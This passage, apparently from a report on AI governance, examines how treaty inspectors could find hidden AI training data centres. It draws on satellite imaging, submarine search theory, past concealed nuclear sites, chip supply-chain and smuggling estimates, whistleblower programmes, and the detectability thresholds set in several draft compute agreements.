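Analysts can also average many measurements of one place, which reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of the number of readings. For example, the 50 chillers warm a single 100-metre pixel by 1.5°C. If weather makes the difference between that pixel and its neighbours vary by about 3°C from night to night, one image can't reliably show the warming, but an average over 36 clear nights has a random error of only 0.5°C, a third of the signal. Researchers used the same effect to pick out the turbines at Southaven by combining several months of nitrogen dioxide readings. A navy can't do this with a patch of ocean because a submarine doesn't stay in one place.

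Averaging does not remove differences that persist. A roof that is warmer than the neighbouring field every night will still be warmer in a 36-night average, whether the building is a data centre or a frozen-fish warehouse.

Repeated radar images from satellites can also reveal activity around a site. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) explains how analysts take radar images of a place from the same path on different dates, overlay them and calculate what has changed. The method works at night and through cloud. In one example, an ordinary photograph shows a road leading into a facility, while the radar comparison shows that something, possibly heavy vehicles or construction, disturbed the road's surface between the two dates. Regular disturbance outside a supposedly empty warehouse would be a reason to look more closely.

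Old photographs may be analysts' greatest advantage in studying a site that cannot move. According to Korda, some companies can now photograph the whole globe daily with 50-centimetre pixels, sharp enough to show cooling towers and substations. Huawei took 20 months to get its first AI building at Horinger running, and daily coverage of a similar project would produce about 600 images. If cloud spoiled two thirds of them, analysts would still have 200. If the owner later put a roof over the cooling plant, photographs taken before then would still show the plant.

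The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, used an archive in this way after Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria in 2007. The IAEA (2008) found from the images that construction had started between 26 April and 4 August 2001. Analysts could date the project seven years later only because the bombing had shown them where to look.

One discovery can start a much wider search. In 2021 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists traced a military exercise in a Chinese state television video to a training area of about 1,000 square kilometres. China was building missile silos there under inflatable domes, which protected the silos from the desert weather and hid them from satellites. Within a month Korda and other researchers had looked for the same domes elsewhere and found three more fields, with room for 320 silos.

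This is an encouraging precedent, because the researchers found hidden military sites across northern China without a separate tip for each one. The covers meant to hide the silos made them easier to find. If a state built several secret data centres to one design, finding one could expose the others in the same way. But a data centre among warehouses would be harder to pick out than a field of domes in a desert, because many of the buildings around it look similar.

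### When every look fails for the same reason

Repeated looks help only if a later look can succeed where the earlier ones failed. Forrest (1975), in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, gives the general formula for n looks:

P = 1 − (1 − g₁) × (1 − g₂) × … × (1 − gₙ)

Here g₂ is the chance that the second look succeeds *given that the first has failed*, and so on. If every look has a 30% chance of finding the target regardless of earlier results, ten looks find it 97% of the time.

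Now suppose that the 30% is an average over different designs. Analysts always recognise three designs in ten and never recognise the other seven, because the cooling equipment is out of sight. The first look still has a 30% chance of finding the site. If it fails, the site must have one of the unrecognisable designs, so every later look will fail too. The overall chance of finding the site therefore stays at 30%, however many times analysts look.

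*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026), a mathematical paper on stationary targets, proves that an optimal search plan's chance of success approaches certainty as search time grows. This result holds only if spending more time searching the right place keeps adding to the chance of detection, so it doesn't apply in this example.

The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how costly the mistake can be. The airliner crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with two flight recorders, each fitted with a beacon that was supposed to emit sound under water. Ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, calculated how likely the ships had been to detect at least one beacon within range. They gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash and the ships a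 90% chance of hearing a working one. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance was

0.99 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.32 ≈ 92%

where 0.64 is the chance that both survived and 0.32 the chance that exactly one did. If a crash that destroyed one beacon would always destroy the other, the chance was only 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Stone and colleagues gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one and used 77%.

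Apparently both beacons had failed. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, confirms that the ships had covered the place where the wreck lay. The next searches used sonar in other areas and found nothing. Stone and colleagues then drew two maps of likely locations. One assumed that the beacons had never worked, and the wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map. A new sonar search found the wreck within a week, almost two years after the crash.

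An analyst who rules out a province because it has no suspicious cooling towers could make the same mistake. Suppose a hidden site has a 50% chance of being in the province. A search would find 90% of sites with visible cooling, but there is a 40% chance that the owner has hidden the cooling completely. The table shows the probability that the site is in the province after searches that found nothing.

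| Empty searches | If the analyst forgets about hidden cooling | If the analyst allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 32% |
| 2 | 1% | 29% |

The careless analyst is almost certain after the second search, but the careful one learns very little from it. Looking for a power supply or a fuel pipeline would be more useful than looking for the towers a third time.

An owner can also deliberately hide work at a site that satellites are watching. In 1998 India prepared nuclear tests at Pokhran, a desert site that American satellites were already monitoring. Crews did much of the work at night and put their equipment back in the same places before morning, so the images showed little change. The tests in May surprised the US government.

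### What the owner gains by staying put

The owner of a data centre can take years to choose a hiding place, while a submarine captain has only hours. The owner could build underground. The excavation might still be visible, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that methods for detecting underground construction may not be able to tell a data centre from other underground structures. The owner could also finish the work before an agreement took effect, when nobody had a duty to declare it, or move into an existing factory. Old photographs of that site would show only a factory being built.

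Land also has far more objects that resemble the target. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, according to Parshall. On average, an area of the country the size of the submarine's three-hour circle contains nearly 6,000 of them, not counting factories. Forrest notes that search theory often ignores false alarms, in effect assuming that they take little of the searcher's time. That may be reasonable over an empty ocean, but in an industrial region, checking false alarms could easily take longer than looking at the images.

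Movement helps searchers identify objects at sea. The International Ice Patrol, which warns ships about icebergs in the North Atlantic, uses an airborne radar that detects both icebergs and ships. According to the Coast Guard's manual, operators tell them apart by working out each object's course and speed from overlapping sweeps. Submarine hunters used the Doppler effect to distinguish a moving submarine from a wreck. Data centres, cold stores and smelters all stay still, so searchers need another way to tell them apart.

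The law also favours the data centre's owner. No state controls the air above the high seas, so patrol aircraft could follow a Soviet submarine almost to the Soviet coast. The Chicago Convention of 1944 recognises each state's complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air above its land and territorial waters. The United States violated Soviet airspace with U-2 spy planes until the Soviet Union shot one down in 1960. Satellites do not need a state's permission to pass over it, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars any state from claiming sovereignty in space.

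Koopmanschap and Barten point out that aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and show details a few centimetres across, but only on the outside. However, states can keep them out, and states are also the owners most likely to run a large concealed site. That rules out many of the methods that have worked best close to a data centre, such as the thermal camera in Memphis and the temperature sensors in Phoenix. Someone might use these methods covertly, but not as routinely as navies patrolled the Atlantic.

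An agreement could restore some of this access. Under the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, more than 30 countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. But the United States withdrew in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and China never joined. Wasil and colleagues suggest that states make a more modest commitment not to interfere with one another's monitoring from space, modelled on the START nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow.

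### Nuclear sites that states tried to hide

The best available evidence on how long a large fixed site can stay hidden comes from several states' attempts to keep nuclear plants secret. Apart from Syria's reactor, the sites in the table are *enrichment plants*, which use thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges to concentrate the type of uranium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb.

| Site | Construction began | Became public | What gave it away |
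|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | August 2002 | An announcement by an exile group |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or earlier | September 2009 | Western intelligence, followed by Iran's declaration |
| Al Kibar, Syria | April to August 2001 | September 2007 | Intelligence that included photographs from inside, followed by an Israeli air strike |
| Yongbyon enrichment plant, North Korea | April 2009, according to North Korea | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to American visitors |
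| Kangson, North Korea (suspected plant) | About 2002 | 2018 | US intelligence, followed by researchers using satellite images |

Intelligence agencies knew about some of these sites before the public did, so the gaps between the dates overstate how long those sites escaped detection. Agencies rarely reveal when they first became suspicious.

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, described the site at Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. Analysts at a Washington research institute then bought satellite images and, in December 2002, used them to identify it as an enrichment plant. The images showed the excavation clearly because Iran was building two enormous halls below ground level and had not yet covered them. The public search had begun with people who knew about the project.

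Fordow was harder to recognise because Iran built it inside a mountain near Qom, where the tunnels could have served many purposes. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, four days before the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they knew of it. American officials believed that Iran disclosed the plant because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Iran said that construction had begun in 2007, but the IAEA had commercial satellite images that showed work between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. These archived images cast doubt on Iran's statement, although satellites had not publicly revealed the site.

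North Korea put the Yongbyon enrichment plant inside an existing building at its best-known nuclear complex, which foreign analysts had watched for decades. In November 2010 it invited the American physicist Siegfried Hecker inside and showed him what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. Photographs of the building's roof would not have revealed them. Some experts doubted that Kangson was an enrichment plant even after researchers named it in 2018.

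### The reactor at Al Kibar

Syria's reactor, in the desert near the Euphrates, is the closest of these cases to a data centre, because it was a large building that needed a great deal of cooling. Commercial images from shortly before the bombing show a large square building, a smaller one nearby, some vehicles, and what was probably a pumping station on the riverbank less than a kilometre away (Al-Bab, 2026). SIPRI's *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* notes that the site had no visible cooling towers and that a large pipeline to the river may have supplied the water. A data centre that sent its heat into a river would also lack conspicuous cooling towers.

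The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) described the reactor as "carefully hidden from view". According to Mother Jones' *Operation Orchard* (2008), American intelligence had evidence going back some years, but officials said it became conclusive only in spring 2007. By then construction had been under way for almost six years, and construction finished that summer.

Photographs from the ground provided the strongest public evidence. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that the CIA's video for reporters included pictures taken inside and around the building at various stages of construction. According to the briefing quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *April 2008 Intelligence News* (2008), the pictures of the reactor vessel, which no satellite could have taken, showed a gas-cooled design similar to North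 Korea's reactor at Yongbyon.

Syria insisted that the building was an ordinary military one. In 2011 the IAEA's director general said only that it was "very likely" a reactor, according to UN News' *Syria ‘very likely’ had an unreported nuclear plant, UN agency chief says* (2011). Firmer evidence came after a new Syrian government let inspectors watch an excavation. In September 2026 the IAEA confirmed that the dig had uncovered cooling infrastructure consistent with a nuclear reactor, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. After Damascus reported a previously undisclosed site, the agency also found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal and a plant that had made fuel for the reactor, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

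The agency's head thought it very possible that the old government had set off explosions to obstruct an investigation. Even so, pipes and foundations were still in the ground 19 years after the air strike. An owner who fears discovery can truck the chips away from a data centre, but removing every trace of its cooling and power supply would be much harder.

### Which way the nuclear comparison errs

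Large AI sites would need far more power than the hidden nuclear plants. The table's power figures for the nuclear plants are based on the number of centrifuges Iran planned for each and a rough allowance of 100 watts per centrifuge, including cooling. For the slow training run, Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s running nonstop could complete 10^27 FLOP in two years. The floor area in the last row is Parshall's figure scaled up to the 320,000 chips of the 90-day run.

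| Site | Power | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Fordow, 3,000 centrifuges | 0.3 MW | Tunnels in a mountain |
| Natanz, 50,000 centrifuges | 5 MW | Two halls of 25,000 to 30,000 m² each |
| Al Kibar | About 25 MW of heat, had it operated | 2,200 m² |
| 10^27 FLOP in two years on H100s | 32 MW | At least 5,000 m² |
| 10^27 FLOP in 90 days on H100s | 420 to 620 MW | About 80,000 m² |

The figure for Al Kibar assumes that it would have produced as much heat as the similar reactor at Yongbyon, which Nuclear Engineering International rates at 5 MW of electricity. A reactor produces several times as much heat as electricity. But Al Kibar never ran, so nobody could have found it by its heat. An AI site has to run for months to be useful, and the 90-day example would release around 20 times as much heat as Al Kibar would have. In this respect, a large AI site would be harder to hide than the nuclear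 record suggests.

Other differences point the opposite way. A reactor has few innocent uses, whereas data centres are ordinary commercial buildings. Intelligence agencies also had good reason to concentrate on Iran, Syria and North Korea, all much smaller than China, which has about 50 times the area of Syria and 80 times that of North Korea. The record also includes only sites that somebody eventually found or suspected, so the number that stayed secret is unknown.

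Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older nuclear inspection system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites because its designers had concentrated on declared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared plants. Governments then gave the IAEA wider powers to investigate suspected sites, often on tips from national intelligence agencies, and Baker knows of no major failure where those stronger rules applied. This record is encouraging, although some failures may have gone unnoticed. It also suggests that finding hidden sites depends on what inspectors are allowed to do after a tip, as well as on the quality of satellite surveillance.

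Time may be the most important difference. Al Kibar took about six years to build, which gave the agencies that long to collect evidence. Huawei's first building at Horinger was running after 20 months, so with another 90 days for training, a similar project could finish in less than two years. Natanz became public in roughly that time, but conclusive evidence on Al Kibar took nearly three times as long. For a site of several hundred megawatts, the extra heat and bigger power supply could well make up for the shorter time. A 32 MW site is much closer to Al Kibar in both power and size, and at the pace of that investigation, its owner would have the finished model years before anyone was sure.

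## What tells searchers where to look, and how do clues add up?

In the Second World War, Allied navies often had a rough position for a German submarine before any ship or aircraft was near it, because the submarines reported to headquarters by radio. Two shore stations could locate a submarine by each measuring the direction of its transmission and finding roughly where the two lines crossed, even if nobody could read the message. Codebreakers who could read it might also learn where the submarine was going, as they did with the Japanese I-52. But codebreaking could fail suddenly. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines an Enigma cipher machine with a fourth rotor, and British codebreakers could read almost none of their messages until December.

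Before a hidden data centre can run, somebody has to buy chips, order transformers, arrange the land and hire staff, and each step creates records or witnesses. Once it is running, it doesn't have to report its position, and its owner can give orders in person and carry the finished model out on a disk. Baker and colleagues include intercepted messages and hacking among the ways a state could find such a site, but they say it is unclear how effective this intelligence work is. The agencies that do it rarely publish their results, and outsiders know far more about the chip trade.

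### Five companies at the start of the chain

Very few firms can make leading AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all of them, whoever designs them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory inside them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. With access to these five companies, inspectors could count almost every new AI chip.

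AI chips are easier to count at some points in the supply chain than at others. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of the world's most advanced silicon wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and network equipment. But the same four took 80 to 85% of TSMC's capacity for joining processors to memory, and nearly all the fast memory sold in late 2025. A secret order for AI wafers might therefore pass as an order for phone chips, while an order for the memory would be much harder to disguise.

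Koopmanschap and Barten propose following each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared site. If that worked, searchers would need to find only the chips that existed before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. However, Huawei's chips, about 6% of those sold in 2025, come from a separate Chinese supply chain, so inspectors would need China's cooperation to count them. The tracking could also miss parts already in storage. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls restricted the trade.

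### Who owns the chips that already exist

To count existing chips, searchers have to reconstruct who bought them. Epoch AI does this mostly from company accounts. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate each customer's share. Epoch AI then checks some of these estimates against the customers' spending on equipment.

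For CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, Epoch AI used the company's own figures. CoreWeave had 53,000 chips and 70 MW of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 MW a year later. The new chips therefore needed

290 MW ÷ 197,000 chips ≈ 1.47 kilowatts each

which is what a server with H100s, or the similar H200s, uses per chip. CoreWeave published only its power capacity for 2025, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that.

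Koopmanschap and Barten took their figure of 15.7 million traced chips out of 20.2 million from this research. The unit appears to be H100-equivalents, not physical chips, and the date the end of 2025. At that time the five largest American owners held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, Epoch AI estimates, while CoreWeave had about 0.85 million H100-equivalents and xAI about 0.55 million. Adding these gives

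0.71 × 20.2 million + 0.85 million + 0.55 million ≈ 15.7 million

The two units are easy to confuse because the number of physical chips sold by then was also about 20 million.

That leaves 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese customers hold 1.12 million, which Epoch AI doesn't divide by company. The other 3.36 million belong to dozens of smaller cloud companies, national AI projects in countries such as France and Singapore, and firms such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 in September 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that searchers could trace most of these too. They put the number with no known owner at around a million and treat it as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That many would be enough for three of the 90-day example runs at once.

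That limit is weaker than it looks, because the errors in the accounts are as large as the gap. Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake that had inflated the holdings of "other" owners by about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that only 16 million of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 were running, because installation takes time. Nobody can tell from sales figures alone whether a chip is waiting in a warehouse or running at a secret site.

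A company already known to own many chips could also divert some of them to a secret training run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips, but not where they are or what they are used for. If a government asked a large company to divert 320,000 H100-equivalents for the example run, that would be about 6% of Google's holdings, well within the margin of error. It would be 29% of all the chips attributed to Chinese customers, so it should be easier to notice there, but estimates for China vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range spans 3 million H100-equivalents, more than nine times the number in the example run.

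Customs records are more useful for working out where chips went. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China made itself. But accounting for all the chips gets harder as sales grow. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, so the example run would need only about two weeks of Broadcom's deliveries.

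### What smugglers got past US export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the best available evidence on how many chips can move unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

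Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first began with chips that had left the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations described 12 cases, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving 50,000 missing. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

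The next step was to allow for false reports and undiscovered smuggling. In simplified form,

total smuggled = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The result depends most on the share detected, which nobody knows. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. Its plausible range is 10 to 80% in the main text and 10 to 60% in a footnote. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and about 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's full simulation, which varies all the inputs together, gave a median of 530,000.

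The second method started inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and *The New York Times* nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by a plausible range of yearly sales for each, generally 204 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a broker, which gave a median of 700,000. The final figure averages the two results, with more weight on the first.

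The two results are close, but they share some evidence. Five of the 12 cases are used in both, and the servers that reporters saw on sale may include some from the Supermicro indictment. Earlier estimates add less support than they seem to because they also share a source. A ChinaTalk analyst's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents builds on a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI's model of the Chinese market is also partly based on that estimate.

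Even the bottom of the range, 290,000, is nearly enough for the example run. But there is no evidence that one buyer collected the chips in one place. One seller described orders of 200 or 300 at a time. Most of the smuggled chips appear to have passed through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies, so a searcher with limited time should start with those firms' accounts. Arresting a repeat smuggler can help long after a delivery, because the evidence often exposes earlier shipments and their buyers.

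### Tenders, permits and suppliers

Paperwork can give searchers an address, which ownership estimates can't. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported finding 39 planned data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, by reading investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. The developers intended to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, including models the United States had barred from sale to China.

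This is an excellent cue for a searcher, because the documents narrow two regions covering about a quarter of China to 39 projects. But the documents record plans, and a developer who can't get the chips may leave the building empty, so someone still has to check each site from above. The developers also had little reason to hide, because they were breaking no Chinese law. A state violating a treaty could classify its tenders and exempt the project from permits.

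It would have more trouble keeping evidence out of its suppliers' records. A data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest asking their manufacturers for sales documents and auditing company accounts for discrepancies. An order for 50 large chillers from a firm that owns only a warehouse would deserve a closer look. Documents can be forged, so Baker and colleagues treat these methods as supplements to evidence from people.

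### People who would know

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who build data centres, maintain them or supply their equipment. At a hidden site, officials, guards and purchasing staff would also know something.

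If each of n people independently has a chance p of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 287 people has a 1% chance of talking, the chance that at least one does is 94%. A state that limited the project to 50 carefully chosen people, each with a 0.1% chance of talking, would cut that to about 5%. The formula probably overstates the searcher's chances in both cases, because the same loyalty checks and fear of punishment affect everyone on the project.

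A formal whistleblower programme would try to raise p. In Baker and colleagues' version, the state regularly sends relevant employees to an office that the inspectors have secured. All visits last the same length of time, so attending doesn't mark anyone as an informer. Employees check the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work, and may notice a false statement even if they hadn't known of a violation. Inspectors could also pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does; it awarded about $600 million in 2023. Rewards encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for claims that someone else can confirm.

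The programme has a gap, because a government won't send the staff of a secret site to meet inspectors. Inspectors are more likely to learn of such a site from a supplier, or from an engineer at a declared data centre who knows where some of the chips went. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs, though someone would still have to build and maintain the site.

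### One site among 100,000 buildings

None of these clues is conclusive. As with the satellite classifier, a test that wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 large buildings produces about 1,000 false alarms. If only one of the 100,000 is a hidden AI site, and the test recognises it 99% of the time, each flagged building has about a 0.1% chance of being the site.

Now add a second test that also catches the site 99% of the time but wrongly flags only 0.1% of other buildings. If its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first test, it will flag about one of the 1,000 false alarms. The chance that both tests catch the real site is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.98, so the probability that a doubly flagged building is the site is

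0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 1) ≈ 50%

This calculation assumes that a hidden site exists. The result falls to about 33% if the chance of that is 50%, and to 9% if the chance is 10%. Chip accounts can help even if they don't point to a particular building, because a large, unexplained gap in a country's accounts makes a hidden site more likely. Analysts should then take every other clue more seriously.

A cue about location helps differently, by removing buildings from the search. If a shipping record places the chips in a district with 2,000 large buildings, the first test alone produces about 20 false alarms instead of 1,000. Analysts could study all 21 flagged buildings closely. The record may be wrong, or the chips may have been moved, but checking 21 buildings takes little effort.

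### Clues with a common cause

The 50% figure depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. Across the whole country, the second test wrongly flags about 100 buildings. The table shows how the figure changes if more of those 100 are also among the first test's 1,000 false alarms.

| Innocent buildings that both tests flag | Chance that a doubly flagged building is the site |
|---|---|
| 1 (unrelated mistakes) | 50% |
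| 10 | 9% |
| 100 (every mistake of the second test repeats one of the first) | 1% |

Both tests are exactly as accurate in the last row as in the first.

Tests for power supply, heat and cooling equipment are likely to be close to the bottom row. A bitcoin mine that draws 30 MW needs a 30 MW connection, gives off 30 MW of heat and has enough equipment outside to remove it. A searcher who found the substation, then the fans, then warm metal at night would have three accurate measurements of the same energy use, but none would show that the building was running AI. Because all three tests measure the same energy use, an owner who hides the computers inside a working smelter could defeat them all at once.

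A second physical measurement is still useful when the first might be wrong. A roof that looks hot in a thermal image may only have been in the sun, and if the building has no large power connection, an analyst can rule it out. The second measurement helps much less in ruling out smelters and other buildings that use a lot of power.

Chip records and human sources fail for other reasons. A smelter has no use for thousands of AI chips, and its workers are unlikely to report racks of servers. Hiding a site from satellites can also create new witnesses. Baker and colleagues point out that an owner who put a data centre under water might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build them, and that company's employees could reveal the site.

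Analysts have to check where each clue came from. Epoch AI bases its figure for xAI's chips largely on its own estimates of the computing capacity at xAI's data centres, which draw on satellite images. Anyone who used that figure to confirm an estimate from the images would be counting the same evidence twice. An informant might likewise be repeating a news story that began with a satellite photograph.

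### From suspicion to inspection

No state would open 1,000 factories to foreign inspectors because a computer program had flagged them. It might open one or two if several unrelated clues pointed there. If each of those sites had a 50% chance of being a hidden training site, half of the visits would still find an innocent owner. Baker and colleagues therefore expect inspectors to depend on other sources for a list of suspected sites.

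Inspectors who get inside can count the chips. If the chips have identity numbers that are hard to forge, the inspectors can also compare those numbers with factory and sales records to find out who first bought them. The same comparison at declared sites could reveal that chips are missing, as Nvidia's count did at Megaspeed.

A visit can still fail if the inspectors go to the wrong place or at the wrong time. In one of Epoch AI's smuggling cases, a broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the installation because the order was so large. Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 chips as allegedly smuggled, and its count excludes attempts known to have failed.

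## How small, scattered or well hidden must computing be to escape detection?

A cluster of 2,400 H100s, as many chips as the Chinese appliance company ordered, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. That amount of computing is the lowest limit at which any of the draft agreements would ban a training run outright. The cluster would need only about 3.6 MW, little more than the largest site that Clymer's satellite program missed. The chance of catching a violation therefore depends heavily on how much computing an agreement allows. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how lowering that limit affects each part of an agreement, and concluded that finding hidden sites becomes unworkable first.

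### From 100,000 chips to a shipping container

Cooling equipment usually reveals a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not one with 1,000. The world has between 1,325 and 30,000 known data centres with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, and that range is too wide to help a searcher much.

A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. It is cooled by a few air-conditioning units of a type found in 43% of American commercial buildings. It draws about 100 kilowatts, as do millions of other business customers, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no feature by which an outside observer could recognise it.

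The table adds the time each site would take to reach three proposed limits, using H100s at 40% utilisation.

| H100s | Approximate power | Can searchers find it if nobody hides it? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much less often | 1 month | 9½ months | 79 years |
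| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 9½ months | 8 years | 790 years |

Active concealment raises the amount of computing that can escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They say this range is very uncertain because hardly anyone has studied how well a determined owner could hide a site.

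Their figure of 10,000 for sites that aren't hidden is also weak, since it comes from Clymer's test alone. They argue that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The first argument overstates what the test shows, because recognising data centres in a sample of images is easier than finding one in a whole country.

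The figure is also based on chips as old as the H100. With chips as efficient as those expected in Google's fifth Omaha building, a 10 MW site could have the computing power of 50,000 H100s and perform 10^25 FLOP in six days.

Other parts of an agreement are less affected by how small a site is. Inspectors can track new chips from the factory whether the limit is 100 chips or 100,000. A secret chip factory would be easier to build if violations required less advanced chips, but it would still be larger and easier to spot than the data centre it supplied.

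### What the draft agreements would forbid

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set numerical limits. One is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The chip and power figures here are for a 90-day run on H100s.

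| Proposal | Banned above | H100s needed | IT power | Monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.5 MW | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 5 MW | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 480 MW | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 480 MW | 10^25 FLOP |

Satellites are well suited to detecting violations of the 10^27 limit. A site that could reach it in 90 days would be one of the larger industrial users of electricity in most countries, and even spreading the work over eight years would require 10,000 H100s. Satellites become unreliable around the 10^25 limit, because 3,200 H100s could reach it in 90 days and about 800 could in a year.

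A training run of 10^24 FLOP is too small for a satellite search to find. Its 320 H100s would fill 40 standard servers and use half a megawatt. Around a million H100-equivalents may have no known owner, enough for some 3,000 such runs at once. Scher and colleagues' draft would gather AI chips into monitored sites and require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100s (two servers). Enforcing that depends on chip records, inspections and informers rather than on finding clusters from above.

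Miotti and colleagues would also limit speed, banning any cluster capable of more than 10^19 FLOP per second and requiring a license above 10^17. Aguirre's limits are ten times as high. If negotiators measure speed at 16-bit precision, an H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the ban would apply above 10,000 H100s under Miotti and colleagues' proposal and above 100,000 under Aguirre's. Those two numbers are also the ends of the range in which Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site. The licensing limits come to 100 and 1,000 H100s, and a search from outside would find few clusters of those sizes even if nobody were hiding them.

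A speed limit also gives inspectors time. A declared cluster just below the limit in Miotti and colleagues' ban would need about eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP, so a single missed inspection would matter less.

### One run at many sites

An owner who needs 320,000 chips might divide them among smaller sites. But chips in one building exchange data over short, very fast cables, while connections between buildings are longer and slower. Webster argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a developer would prefer one large campus for this reason.

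Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each site keeps a complete copy. After each training step, the sites have to combine the changes they have calculated. At two bytes per weight, one set of changes is 16 trillion bits, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection that carries 100 billion bits a second. If the chips calculate for five seconds and then wait for the exchange, they work for only

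5 ÷ (5 + 160) ≈ 3%

of the time. Low-communication training reduces the waiting by letting each site take many steps alone. With an exchange every 500 steps, the chips calculate for 2,500 seconds out of every 2,660, or 94% of the time. The copies drift apart between exchanges, however, so the combined model may learn less from the same number of FLOP than it would in one building.

Memory sets a minimum size for each site. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chips store the recent history of each weight as well as its value. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 16 trillion bytes. An H100 holds 80 billion, so every site would need at least 200 H100s. Smaller sites would have to divide the model between them, which requires far more communication.

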